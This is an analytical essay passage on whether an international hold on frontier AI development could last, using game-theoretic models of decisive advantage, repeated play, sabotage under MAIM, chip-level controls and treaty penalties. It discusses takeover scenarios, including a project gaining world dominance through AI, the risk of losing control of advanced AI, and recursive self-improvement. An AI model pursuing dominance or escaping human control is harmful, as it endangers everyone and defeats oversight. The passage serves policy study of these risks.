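A company would have even further to go. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would have only a modest share of world output. Anthropic is now much bigger than that project, but its July revenue was only about 1/1,800 of world GDP. Another commenter objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world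 if it could overpower the main armies.

Christiano thought that a state would probably seize a dominant company's assets before the company could seize anyone else's. Governments have already shown that they can intervene. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. But Christiano thought a company might escape seizure if AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, because a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could then have 90 percent before anyone had adjusted.

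### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not take over the world.

American leaders had the option of building up the nuclear arsenal, threatening a first strike and carrying it out if necessary. Walker describes serious discussion of this plan in *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter for the magazine Dialogue, and believes that "quintessentially human considerations" held the United States back.

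Another explanation is that a first strike would have failed. One participant in the 2014 discussion argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the country recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third said the United States would probably have declined even a 50 percent chance of world domination if the other 50 percent was its own destruction.

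We can't test this, but the American nuclear monopoly did not reliably let the United States win even smaller confrontations. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb. Spies inside the American project then helped it build one, which it tested in 1949, about four years after Hiroshima.

If scruples kept the United States from attempting a takeover, a less scrupulous government with the same lead might attempt one. If the United States instead had too few bombs and too few ways to deliver them, a leader's chances depend on how quickly it can turn its advantage into usable weapons. AI helps with this because a finished model can run in thousands of copies as soon as chips are available, though drones and missiles still take time to build.

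### Keeping control, and surviving sabotage

Winning also requires the winner's AI to do what the winner wants. The strongest argument that it will is that a lead also helps with safety. A project that is ahead has more capable systems to study and to use as alignment researchers, and if its lead is large, it can slow down when something goes wrong without falling behind.

A party that breaks a hold is badly placed to do this, though, because it moves on before alignment researchers have had the time the hold was meant to give them. If it works in secret, few outsiders can check for mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They also describe a slower failure, in which leaders whose AI follows every instruction could still hand over more and more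 decisions to keep up with competitors, until they no longer governed in any real sense.

The last premise is that rivals can't stop the project. Secrecy might protect it for a while, and its AI agents might repair security flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. But a more convincing prize gives rivals a stronger motive to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AI project could currently fend off a determined major power.

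Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply their doubts to the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which advancing alone is worth 4 (T), mutual restraint 3 (C), mutual racing 2 (R) and holding alone 0 (S). They lower R to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and T to 3 because of their doubts about dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This result is weaker than it sounds. If the rival holds, a country now gets 3 whether it holds or advances. If the rival advances, it gets 1 by advancing and 0 by holding. Advancing is never worse, so a country with even slight doubts about its rival should still advance. Trust can support a hold only if T is below C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's wider case against racing also relies on the extra benefits of cooperation and on the danger of provoking a rival that would otherwise hold back.

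### When breaking the hold stops paying

Suppose, for illustration, that a country values dominance at 100, a hold that both sides keep at 60, an open race at 30 and losing control of its AI at 0. Suppose also that breaking the hold is certain to bring dominance if the country keeps control of its AI. With a 90 percent chance of keeping control, breaking the hold is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. With a 50 percent chance it is worth 50, so the country does better by breaking the hold only if its chance of keeping control is above 60 percent.

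The lead might also turn out not to be decisive, in which case the rival responds and the two end up in a race. If c is the chance of keeping control and d is the chance that the lead is decisive, breaking the hold is worth:

c × (100d + 30(1 − d))

| Chance that the lead is decisive | Value with 90% control | Value with 50% control | Chance of control needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 50 | 60% |
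| 75% | 74.3 | 41.3 | 73% |
| 50% | 58.5 | 32.5 | 92% |
| 25% | 42.8 | 23.8 | not possible |

When the chance of a decisive lead is below 43 percent, breaking the hold isn't worthwhile even for a country that is certain it can control its AI. A decisive lead requires all four premises other than control to be true. If each were 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 percent.

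A country can't easily choose the best cell of the table, either, because the speed that makes a lead decisive also makes losing control more likely. A cautious breach with a 90 percent chance of control and a 25 percent chance of a decisive lead is worth 42.8. A reckless breach with a 50 percent chance of control and a lead that is certain to be decisive is worth 50, which is still less than the hold.

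The valuations matter as much as the probabilities. A government that values the hold at only 40, perhaps because it expects the deal to collapse anyway, would take either gamble. Even if the lead were certain to be decisive, a government that counts losing control as −100 instead of 0 would need an 80 percent chance of keeping control, rather than 60 percent, to justify breaking the hold.

### Why an illusory prize can still break a hold

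Nobody can test a decisive advantage in advance, so a party may badly misjudge its chances of getting one. Suppose a government believes that its lead would certainly be decisive and that it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control, so it expects breaking the hold to be worth 90. If the lead really has a 25 percent chance of being decisive and the government has a 50 percent chance of keeping control, it has given up 60 for something worth 23.8, and it has probably deprived its rival of the benefits of the hold as well.

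Mistakes of this kind don't average out, because a single party can end a hold. If nine of ten parties correctly judge that breaking it wouldn't benefit them, the tenth can still break it. The party most likely to do so is the one that most overestimates the prize or is most overconfident about controlling its AI.

A party's belief also affects what its rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a country can find its enemy's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Similarly, a government that hears its rival talk about winning the AI race may conclude that the rival will break the hold, and prepare to do the same. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to human-level AI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. They feared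 that if one country raced to beat its rival, the rival might start racing too.

A government that is sure no lead in AI can be decisive has less reason to break the hold after a rival cheats. It can expect to catch up, so by holding alone it would lose some money and influence but not its independence. A government that sees even a 10 percent chance of a decisive lead would find it much harder to keep holding, because it would be risking permanent subjugation on its own judgment of a technology that nobody has built.

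## Why the threat of later retaliation may not deter

A hold lasts for years, so a country considering breaking it has to think about how its rival will behave afterward. This gives a hold some chance of working even in a prisoner's dilemma, where both countries would advance if they chose only once.

### How repetition can sustain a hold

Suppose the two countries in Gan's example play the game every year, with no final year, and each year a country gets 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 2.5 if both hold (C) and 1.0 if both race (R). Each country holds as long as the other has always held, and races forever after a single breach. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

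The threat of later retaliation deters a country less if the country cares little about later years. The discount factor, d, is the value today of receiving 1 a year from now. With d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A government has a low d if it is impatient, expects to lose office soon or doubts that the arrangement will last.

A country that keeps the hold gets C every year. One that breaks it gets T in the first year and R in every later year. Once d has shrunk the later payoffs, the first year makes up a share 1 − d of the total weight and all the later years together make up d. Holding is therefore at least as good as cheating when:

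C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR

Solving for d gives:

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 0.32

The threat of retaliation deters easily if the rival notices a breach quickly, because cheating then makes sense only for a government that values next year's payoff at less than a third of this year's. Deterrence is harder if the rival is slow to notice. If a breach goes unanswered for three years, the cheater collects a payoff of 3.2 in each of them, and the yearly discount factor has to be at least 0.68 for the threat to deter.

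Racing forever is also harsher than necessary, because one year of racing followed by a return to the hold is enough to deter a country whose d is at least 0.47. But a year of racing leaves both sides with more capable systems, so they can't return to quite the same hold.

The general result is the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a broad form in 1986. If players are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than its opponents could hold it down to. Permanent restraint and permanent racing are both such equilibria, so the theorem shows that a hold can last but can't be used to predict that it will.

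Gan's numbers are for a single contest, so applying them every year is only an illustration. If mutual holding carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years would be about 12 percent.

### When one breach can end the contest

A grim trigger works only if the victim can still retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would take that ability away for good. Mathematicians call such a situation, which nobody can leave once it arises, an absorbing state.

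Let q be the chance that one year of cheating ends the contest in the cheater's favor, and let w be what the winner then gets every year. Otherwise the rival responds and the two race as before. The hold survives if:

C ≥ (1 − d)T + d[qw + (1 − q)R]

Take w = 10, which is four times the value of a mutual hold.

| Chance that a breach ends the contest (q) | Lowest discount factor that sustains the hold |
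|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.54 |
| 15% | 0.82 |
| above 16.7% | none |

Each year after a breach is worth 10q + (1 − q) on average. When q is one-sixth, that equals 2.5, the same as a year of the hold. When q is higher, a breach yields more than the hold in both the first year and later years, so the hold cannot be sustained however much the parties value the future.

A government that thinks in decades can even have a stronger reason to cheat than one that thinks only about this year. This happens once q passes 24 percent, because the years after a breach are then worth more than the first year's 3.2.

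The cutoff for q is (C − R) / (w − R), so it depends heavily on the prize, w. If the winner has an even chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, the average prize falls from 10 to 5 and the cutoff rises to 37.5 percent. With a prize of 100, the cutoff would be 1.5 percent. Nobody has measured q or w, and there are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive.

Mathematicians have extended the folk theorem to games whose circumstances change from round to round, but *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) notes that several of these extensions rely on assumptions that exclude games with multiple absorbing states and different payoffs in each. An AI race that either side could win is such a game. Cooperation might still be possible, but the theorem no longer guarantees that patience will be enough. In Root's model of the US-China race, repeated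 play adds to the instability, as do the "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce.

The outlook is better if the only possible ending is a disaster for everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed, including zero, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better of the two systems is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, but it can never eliminate the rival.

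In the basic version, each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so a cheater cannot profit before the other responds. Where a race is a credible punishment, the firms can keep pace with safety research forever if and only if each would earn more that way (C) than in a race (R).

The threat of retaliation may not deter a firm that can hide a new model until it is deployed, because the firm builds a lead that persists after its rival starts racing. If the risk is high enough, a hold can survive however long the rival's response is delayed. At intermediate levels of risk, it survives only if the delay is below a certain limit. If the risk is low enough, no hold survives, however short the delay.

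### What the parties earn in the meantime

A breach might also end the contest without the cheater winning, since a rival could still win instead. Abraham and colleagues allow for this in a repeated version of their RAND model, where the two countries choose their pace in each round. Each round carries a fixed chance that one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, which ends the game. If either country was accelerating in that round, both suffer harm.

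In the model, the two countries are alike, and each can see whether the other has cheated. Until AGI arrives, they earn returns from the AI they have developed so far.

Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, k the shared harm, and g the expected gain from being more likely to finish first. Let c, r and t be a country's interim returns when both keep the baseline pace, when both accelerate and when it alone accelerates. A grim trigger sustains restraint if:

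k + ((1 − a) / a) × (c − r) > a × g + (1 − a) × (t − r)

For example, suppose that accelerating alone is worth 3 in the race for AGI, the shared harm is 1, and the interim returns are 1 for mutual restraint, 0.5 for mutual acceleration and 1.5 for accelerating alone. Restraint then lasts if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 39 percent. When AGI is remote, a cheater gives up many rounds of good returns for a small chance of winning soon, but when AGI is close, the cheater has few such rounds to lose.

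The threat of later retaliation deters only if the parties gain more from restraint than from racing in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues assume this when they conclude that cooperation can be stable, but it may well be false for AI companies, whose revenue grows as their models improve. If mutual acceleration returned 1.5 per round and accelerating alone returned 2, restraint would fail in this example however remote AGI was. So a hold may need to give its parties something valuable while it lasts, such as cheaper access to chips or a share of each other's gains.

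The model is also a limited guide to a pause because it assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in a round whether or not the countries accelerate. Restraint in the model therefore makes AGI safer but never delays it. The purpose of a pause is delay, which would also give the parties longer to collect their interim returns.

### Does an absorbing state make a pause impossible?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it can't work even in principle. Repeated interaction sustains cooperation, they say, only while each side still has something to lose from later retaliation. Past some level of capability, a lead in AI would reinforce itself until everyone else had to give in. A country could reach that level in secret, before its rivals could retaliate, and gain more than it would from continued restraint. A rational country would therefore do so, and its rivals would expect this and start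 racing now.

Part of this argument misreads the folk theorem, which doesn't require any chance that the game will last forever. A game with a 5 percent chance of ending each year is certain to end eventually, but a grim trigger can still work because players discount the future only a little more. Deterrence is more likely to fail when one player can end the game and profit from doing so.

Another problem is the size of the prize, w. If w is finite, a pause is impossible only if q is above the cutoff in the formula above. The forum post *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* lets w approach infinity, which pushes the cutoff down to zero, so advancing beats cooperating however small the chance of success. But an infinite prize would also justify a gamble that was almost certain to kill everyone, and the post's author has since called the assumption a mistake.

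q might be below it for several reasons. Nobody knows where the finish line is, so a country that cheats gains only a chance of reaching it, and may cause a disaster on the way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance toward an unknown point at which disaster ends all their profits. If the risk eventually outweighs the profit from advancing, and each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past a certain level. If news of a stop travels too slowly, an endless race becomes an equilibrium. Uncertainty about the finish line therefore restrains rivals best when they can watch each other closely.

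The length of a breach matters too. Suppose a cheater has a 30 percent chance of a decisive win over a full year, with the same risk every month. Its chance in one month is then only 3 percent, and it would need about six months to reach the one-sixth cutoff. The early months might be even less dangerous because a lead takes time to build, unless AI suddenly made research much faster. The claim that a pause is impossible therefore depends largely on rivals being slow to detect and answer a breach.

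States also deal with each other on many smaller issues. The United States and China have to negotiate over trade, investment and military incidents, and either could retaliate in those areas for a breach of the hold. If a failed breach lowered the cheater's payoff in these other dealings by an extra 1 per year, the cutoff for q would rise from 17 to 25 percent. This doesn't help if the breach succeeds, because tariffs would do little harm to a country with complete control of the world. The victim must also be willing to accept the harm that retaliating would do to itself.

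### A deal that survives the finish line

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, show that an absorbing state doesn't rule out cooperation. Capability accumulates in their model, so each round starts where the last one ended. A country can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both sides. Any new discovery could turn out to be "transformative AI," the absorbing state, which ends the race with a permanent benefit for the winner and a permanent cost for the loser.

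The two countries can sometimes avoid this race with a grim trigger. The follower stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which may be racing until one wins.

When even a distant follower would keep racing without a deal, a deal may work only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one example, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one, and the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower would rather try to overtake it, and if the leader is three ahead, it is so likely to win anyway that it would rather stop sharing.

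Higher stakes can make the deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per round, the deal did not work at any gap, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share its discoveries.

In another version, the follower can do research in secret. The deal sometimes fails, but it can survive if transformative AI is probably far away or if accidents are likely enough to deter the follower and expose it.

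This is weaker support for a capability hold than it may seem, because the leader keeps advancing throughout and is guaranteed to win the largest prize, reaching transformative AI first. Under a hold, both countries would have to resist pursuing that prize.

The parties could also reduce the prize for cheating by replacing a single agreement not to build superintelligence with a series of ceilings, checking compliance before raising each one. A country that cheated would then gain only one step. If a single step had a 3 percent chance of being decisive, a country with d of at least 0.37 would keep the hold. A country that cheated would also risk losing the later steps.

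But q probably wouldn't stay at 3 percent. As the ceiling rises, each further step is more likely to be decisive, so limits that worked well at first could fail near the top. This is a reason to stop raising the ceiling well below the level at which a single undetected step could be decisive, even if the hold has worked perfectly until then.

### When everyone knows the last day

Suppose a hold between two countries lasts exactly five years and both expect an open race afterward. In the fifth year, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both advance, as they would if they faced the choice only once. In the fourth year, each knows the other will advance next year anyway, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them and both advance. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both advance from the first year.

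As Abraham and colleagues explain, the end-game problem is that a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect in every round.

Governments may not reason backward through all five years, or may doubt that their rivals will, so a breach shortly before the end is more plausible than an immediate collapse. Breaching in the last months is especially tempting in AI, because a lead built just before the hold expires carries over into the race that follows. A trust dilemma doesn't have to unravel this way, because everyone keeping the hold is an equilibrium even in the final year.

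The threat of retaliation deters much better when countries don't know when the hold will end. Suppose the hold might end at random each year, with a race to follow, and no single breach can be decisive. A country with d = 0.95 would still keep the hold if the chance of it ending each year were as high as 66 percent, because the hold might always last another year, and a breach would put that year's benefits at risk.

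Experimenters use random endings so that players can't plan to cheat in the last round. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players complete five rounds, after which the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. An unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps, while a safe one moves the player 1 step and costs 1. The prize for each round is 4, and the final prize is 100. Even with the random ending, falling behind drives players toward unsafe development, according to the paper's title.

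Cash payments can give an agreement an end point that isn't in its terms. Stafford and Trager consider a leader that pays the follower to stay out of the race. The leader keeps advancing, so the gap widens until the follower is no longer a threat and the payments stop. The follower can foresee this and would resume racing before then. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier, and the deal can collapse before the first payment. It can survive if discoveries are rare enough, because the payments would then probably last a long time. Sharing technology instead of paying cash avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant.

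The parties to a fixed-term hold, such as Finke's five-year scheme, could reduce the danger by deciding on any extension well before the final year. They could also agree to restart together under inspection, so that a country that prepared early would gain little. Replacing the end date with a safety condition helps only while nobody can tell when the parties will meet it. If both governments come to believe that the next advance in AI could be decisive, they may behave as though the hold were in its final year, whatever date the treaty gives.

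## Penalties that take effect at once

The threat to race later deters a breach only if the victim will still be able to race. A penalty that takes effect during the breach avoids this problem, because the violator loses its gain before using it. A rival could attack the project, limits built into the chips could stop it from running, or the other parties could impose sanctions and cut off the supply of chips.

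### Sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, MAIM relies on preemption, meaning that a state disables the project before it succeeds. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, instead deters a nuclear attack by guaranteeing retaliation.

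The clearest trigger for intervention in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion," meaning recursive self-improvement without human researchers. A state that saw a rival start one could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. Each state decides for itself when to act, and the simplest version of this arrangement needs no treaty.

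*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may drift into this arrangement by default. It lists earlier cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's program and, with Israel, on Iran's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapons program they fear. But the attackers were either already at war with the target or far stronger, so the cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

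A state also has to notice a project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers, the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and attacking what it took for a superintelligence project. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

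Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't make the threat more effective at enforcing a hold. The trigger is also closer now than when they wrote. If AI companies are close to fully automating their research, as employees said in July 2026, a state that waits for a recursion has little margin for error.

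A hold could set the trigger earlier, at activities outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also worked on its draft treaty, recommends this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He also argues that MAIM is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Parties to a hold avoid this problem if they agree on inspections when they enter it.

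Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers track a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it, they can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued, more slowly.

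*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that even sabotage that works may not deter. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. In Gan's numbers, breaking the hold is worth 3.2 if nobody stops it, and holding is worth 2.5. Suppose that prompt sabotage restores the hold, and the party that broke it loses only the extra 0.6 it spent on advancing. That leaves it with 1.9, so sabotage has to succeed at least 54 percent of the time to deter. If the party also loses data centers or trade worth another 1, about 30 percent is enough. If it lost nothing from a failed attempt, only sabotage that was certain to succeed would deter it.

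Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Early attacks give the rival reason to expect worse, and protecting a project against sabotage takes resources away from research. If the rival continues, other states learn how hostile its intentions are. These effects might slow a breach, but a hold would still need a way to end the breach.

An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and a US government that expected this could ignore their threats to attack.

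Hendrycks and Khoja think that norms will change as governments understand the stakes, and that even vague threats can work. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, although Washington has never specified exactly which attacks would trigger retaliation. The comparison is weak, because a rival would gain little lasting benefit from causing a peacetime blackout but might gain a great deal from superintelligence.

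Better defenses could make escalation more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead hope to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience might keep a crisis from turning violent, but it would also protect a party breaking a hold.

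### Rules and keys inside the chips

If parties build the penalty into the chips, nobody has to break into a data center to impose it. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block certain actions. The full system is still a proposal.

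In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report information that lets each country check that the other is complying. A country that finds a breach responds by other means, probably including restarting its own frontier AI development. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limits themselves, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. The limits take effect before any government has decided anything. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the major powers, so no country could lift the limits on its own chips alone. It could still start making unrestricted chips, but that would give the others time to react.

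Countries could also hold keys to each other's chips. Each bloc's chips would need an operating license from the other bloc, which could shut down much of its rival's AI by withholding the license. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive variant of MAIM and expect countries to use it mainly as leverage. How quickly the penalty took effect would depend on how long each license lasted. A monthly license could leave a cheater with several weeks of computing, while a daily one would risk a shutdown whenever the blocs quarreled. Finke treats shared keys as the favorable case and expects that, without them, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

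Automatic rules sound safer than reports, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. Their test is which agreement gives the first country to defect the smaller head start. They value a lasting agreement at 1, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Let v be the value of winning the race, p the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and h the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. The agreement is stable when:

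v × (1 − p) × h < 1

If p is 10 percent, h has to be below 74 percent when v is 1.5 and below 56 percent when v is 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that defeat by other humans is probably better than extinction, so the real limits may be lower.

Under a verification-based agreement, the victim's chips are unrestricted, so it can respond as soon as it detects the breach if it has kept the ability to restart quickly. In that case, h might stay close to 50 percent. Under a ruleset, a country that secretly finds a way around the rules can unlock its own chips while its rival's remain locked. If that raised h to 90 percent, defecting in the first example would be worth 1.2, more than the agreement is worth. At 60 percent, it would be worth only 0.8.

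A software flaw would be especially dangerous because it could free a huge number of chips at once. A cheater might also be able to shut down its rival's chips. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock unless all the major powers had signed a new one. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the old version, but a country could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for itself.

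The ranking reverses if a country could win outright or cause a catastrophe with a short burst of rule-breaking, before anyone responds. A prompt report would then come too late to help the victim, so chips that block the breach would be more useful. Aarne and Petrie considered this scenario implausible in April 2025, because with nearly real-time verification the country might have only hours to carry out the decisive action. Their conclusion therefore applies best to the early stages of a hold. If the parties keep raising the ceiling until a single step could be decisive, the case for automatic rules becomes much stronger.

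Both kinds of agreement fail if a country can tamper with enough chips unnoticed. Random testing makes large-scale tampering difficult. If inspectors test one in every thousand new chips, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, and are almost certain to catch at least one of 10,000. A secret frontier training run would need thousands of chips, but stealing a finished model might require compromising only one. Older chips would have no such controls, so inspectors would have to find and monitor them separately.

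### Penalties in a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for controls on chips but relies mainly on governments to punish a breach. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, it goes to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can call for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

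The draft also uses the supply of chips as a penalty. Members can normally buy AI chips from one another under supervision, but sellers must normally refuse countries outside the agreement. This works slowly because a country keeps the chips it has, and it is weaker against a country that can make its own, as China has begun to do. A faster provision requires an operator to switch off a data center's AI chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, so a party gains little by obstructing inspectors.

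These procedures are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Challenge inspections require consensus on the council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, and each can veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

The remaining option is a "Protective Action," which any party may take without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement. That party can sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy the data center. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action, and the council reviews it afterward. This is close to MAIM with written rules. The promise might keep other countries out of the conflict, but the country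 under attack is the least likely to honor it.

Scher and colleagues concede that such penalties have failed before. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures left out of the draft, such as placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it, or installing kill switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters. A kill switch would close the gap in the council's powers, because the accused country could not veto its use.

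### When punishment hurts the punisher

Most of these penalties also harm the party that imposes them. A strike risks war, sanctions hurt the punisher's own exporters, and a country that shuts off its rival's chips should expect the rival to do the same. After a breach, the victim may decide that punishing it isn't worth the harm to itself. A party that foresees this when considering a breach has little reason to fear the penalty.

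Gan's numbers can illustrate when a threat to strike is believable. After a breach, the victim can race, which is worth 1.0, or strike. Suppose a strike that doesn't start a war has an even chance of restoring the hold, worth 2.5, and otherwise leads to a race. Such a strike is worth 1.75 on average. If war would leave the victim with nothing, striking is better than racing only when the chance of war is below 43 percent.

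That limit depends on how much the victim fears a race. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20 percent, instead of Gan's 40 percent, values racing at 1.6 and should strike only if the chance of war is below 22 percent. If the strike also has a one-in-five chance of working, the limit falls to 10 percent. A government that plays down the dangers of AI in public therefore makes its threats less believable.

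Small breaches are even harder to punish. Few governments would risk war because a rival had trained a model slightly above the ceiling, but ten such steps could add up to a breakout. Wildeford and Delaney raise this problem, known as salami slicing, as does the MIRI essay. Smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a week without licenses, would be easier to carry out and could apply from the first step.

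Penalties are also more believable when they take effect unless somebody intervenes. A government has to order a missile strike, but it can let a license lapse by doing nothing. Rules built into hardware don't depend on the government's resolve at all, and a deposit that a party forfeits if it cheats could work in much the same way. But a false alarm or technical fault can also trigger an automatic penalty, and a country whose data centers suddenly shut down may conclude that its rival has started to break out.

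## How suspicion of cheating undermines a hold

A hold can collapse even if nobody has cheated. If a country will hold only while it trusts its rival to hold, losing that trust is enough to end the arrangement.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in 1978. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe. The rivals respond, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when rivals couldn't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

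Under a capability hold, defensive and offensive preparations would look very similar. A country that fears a breach would want to keep its training teams together and its chips ready so that it could restart quickly, and so would a country planning a breakout. The kind of agreement that Aarne and Petrie prefer relies on this readiness to restart.

### What one false alarm can do

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the rival is cheating, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the rival would be cheating in 100, and 80 of those would set off the alarm. It would be honest in 900, and 180 of those would set off the alarm too. So only 80 of the 260 alarms are real, and the chance of cheating after an alarm is:

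(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31 percent

Whether 31 percent is enough to justify racing depends on the payoffs. When mutual holding (C) is worth more than advancing alone (T), a country needs a minimum level of confidence that its rival is holding. In the modified version of Gan's example that level was 67 percent, so the country does better by racing once its suspicion passes 33 percent. Other payoffs move the limit:

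| Payoffs | Race if suspicion is above | After one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's example, with a 40 percent risk from advancing alone | 33% | Hold, barely |
| The same, but holding alone is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 27% | Race |
| Gan's original example, with a penalty that cuts T from 3.2 to 2.2 | 43% | Hold |
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 89% | Hold |

In the first row, holding is worth 1.85 after the alarm and racing is worth 1.83. If the government's initial suspicion had been 12 percent instead of 10, the alarm would have raised it to 35 percent, and racing would have been the better choice.

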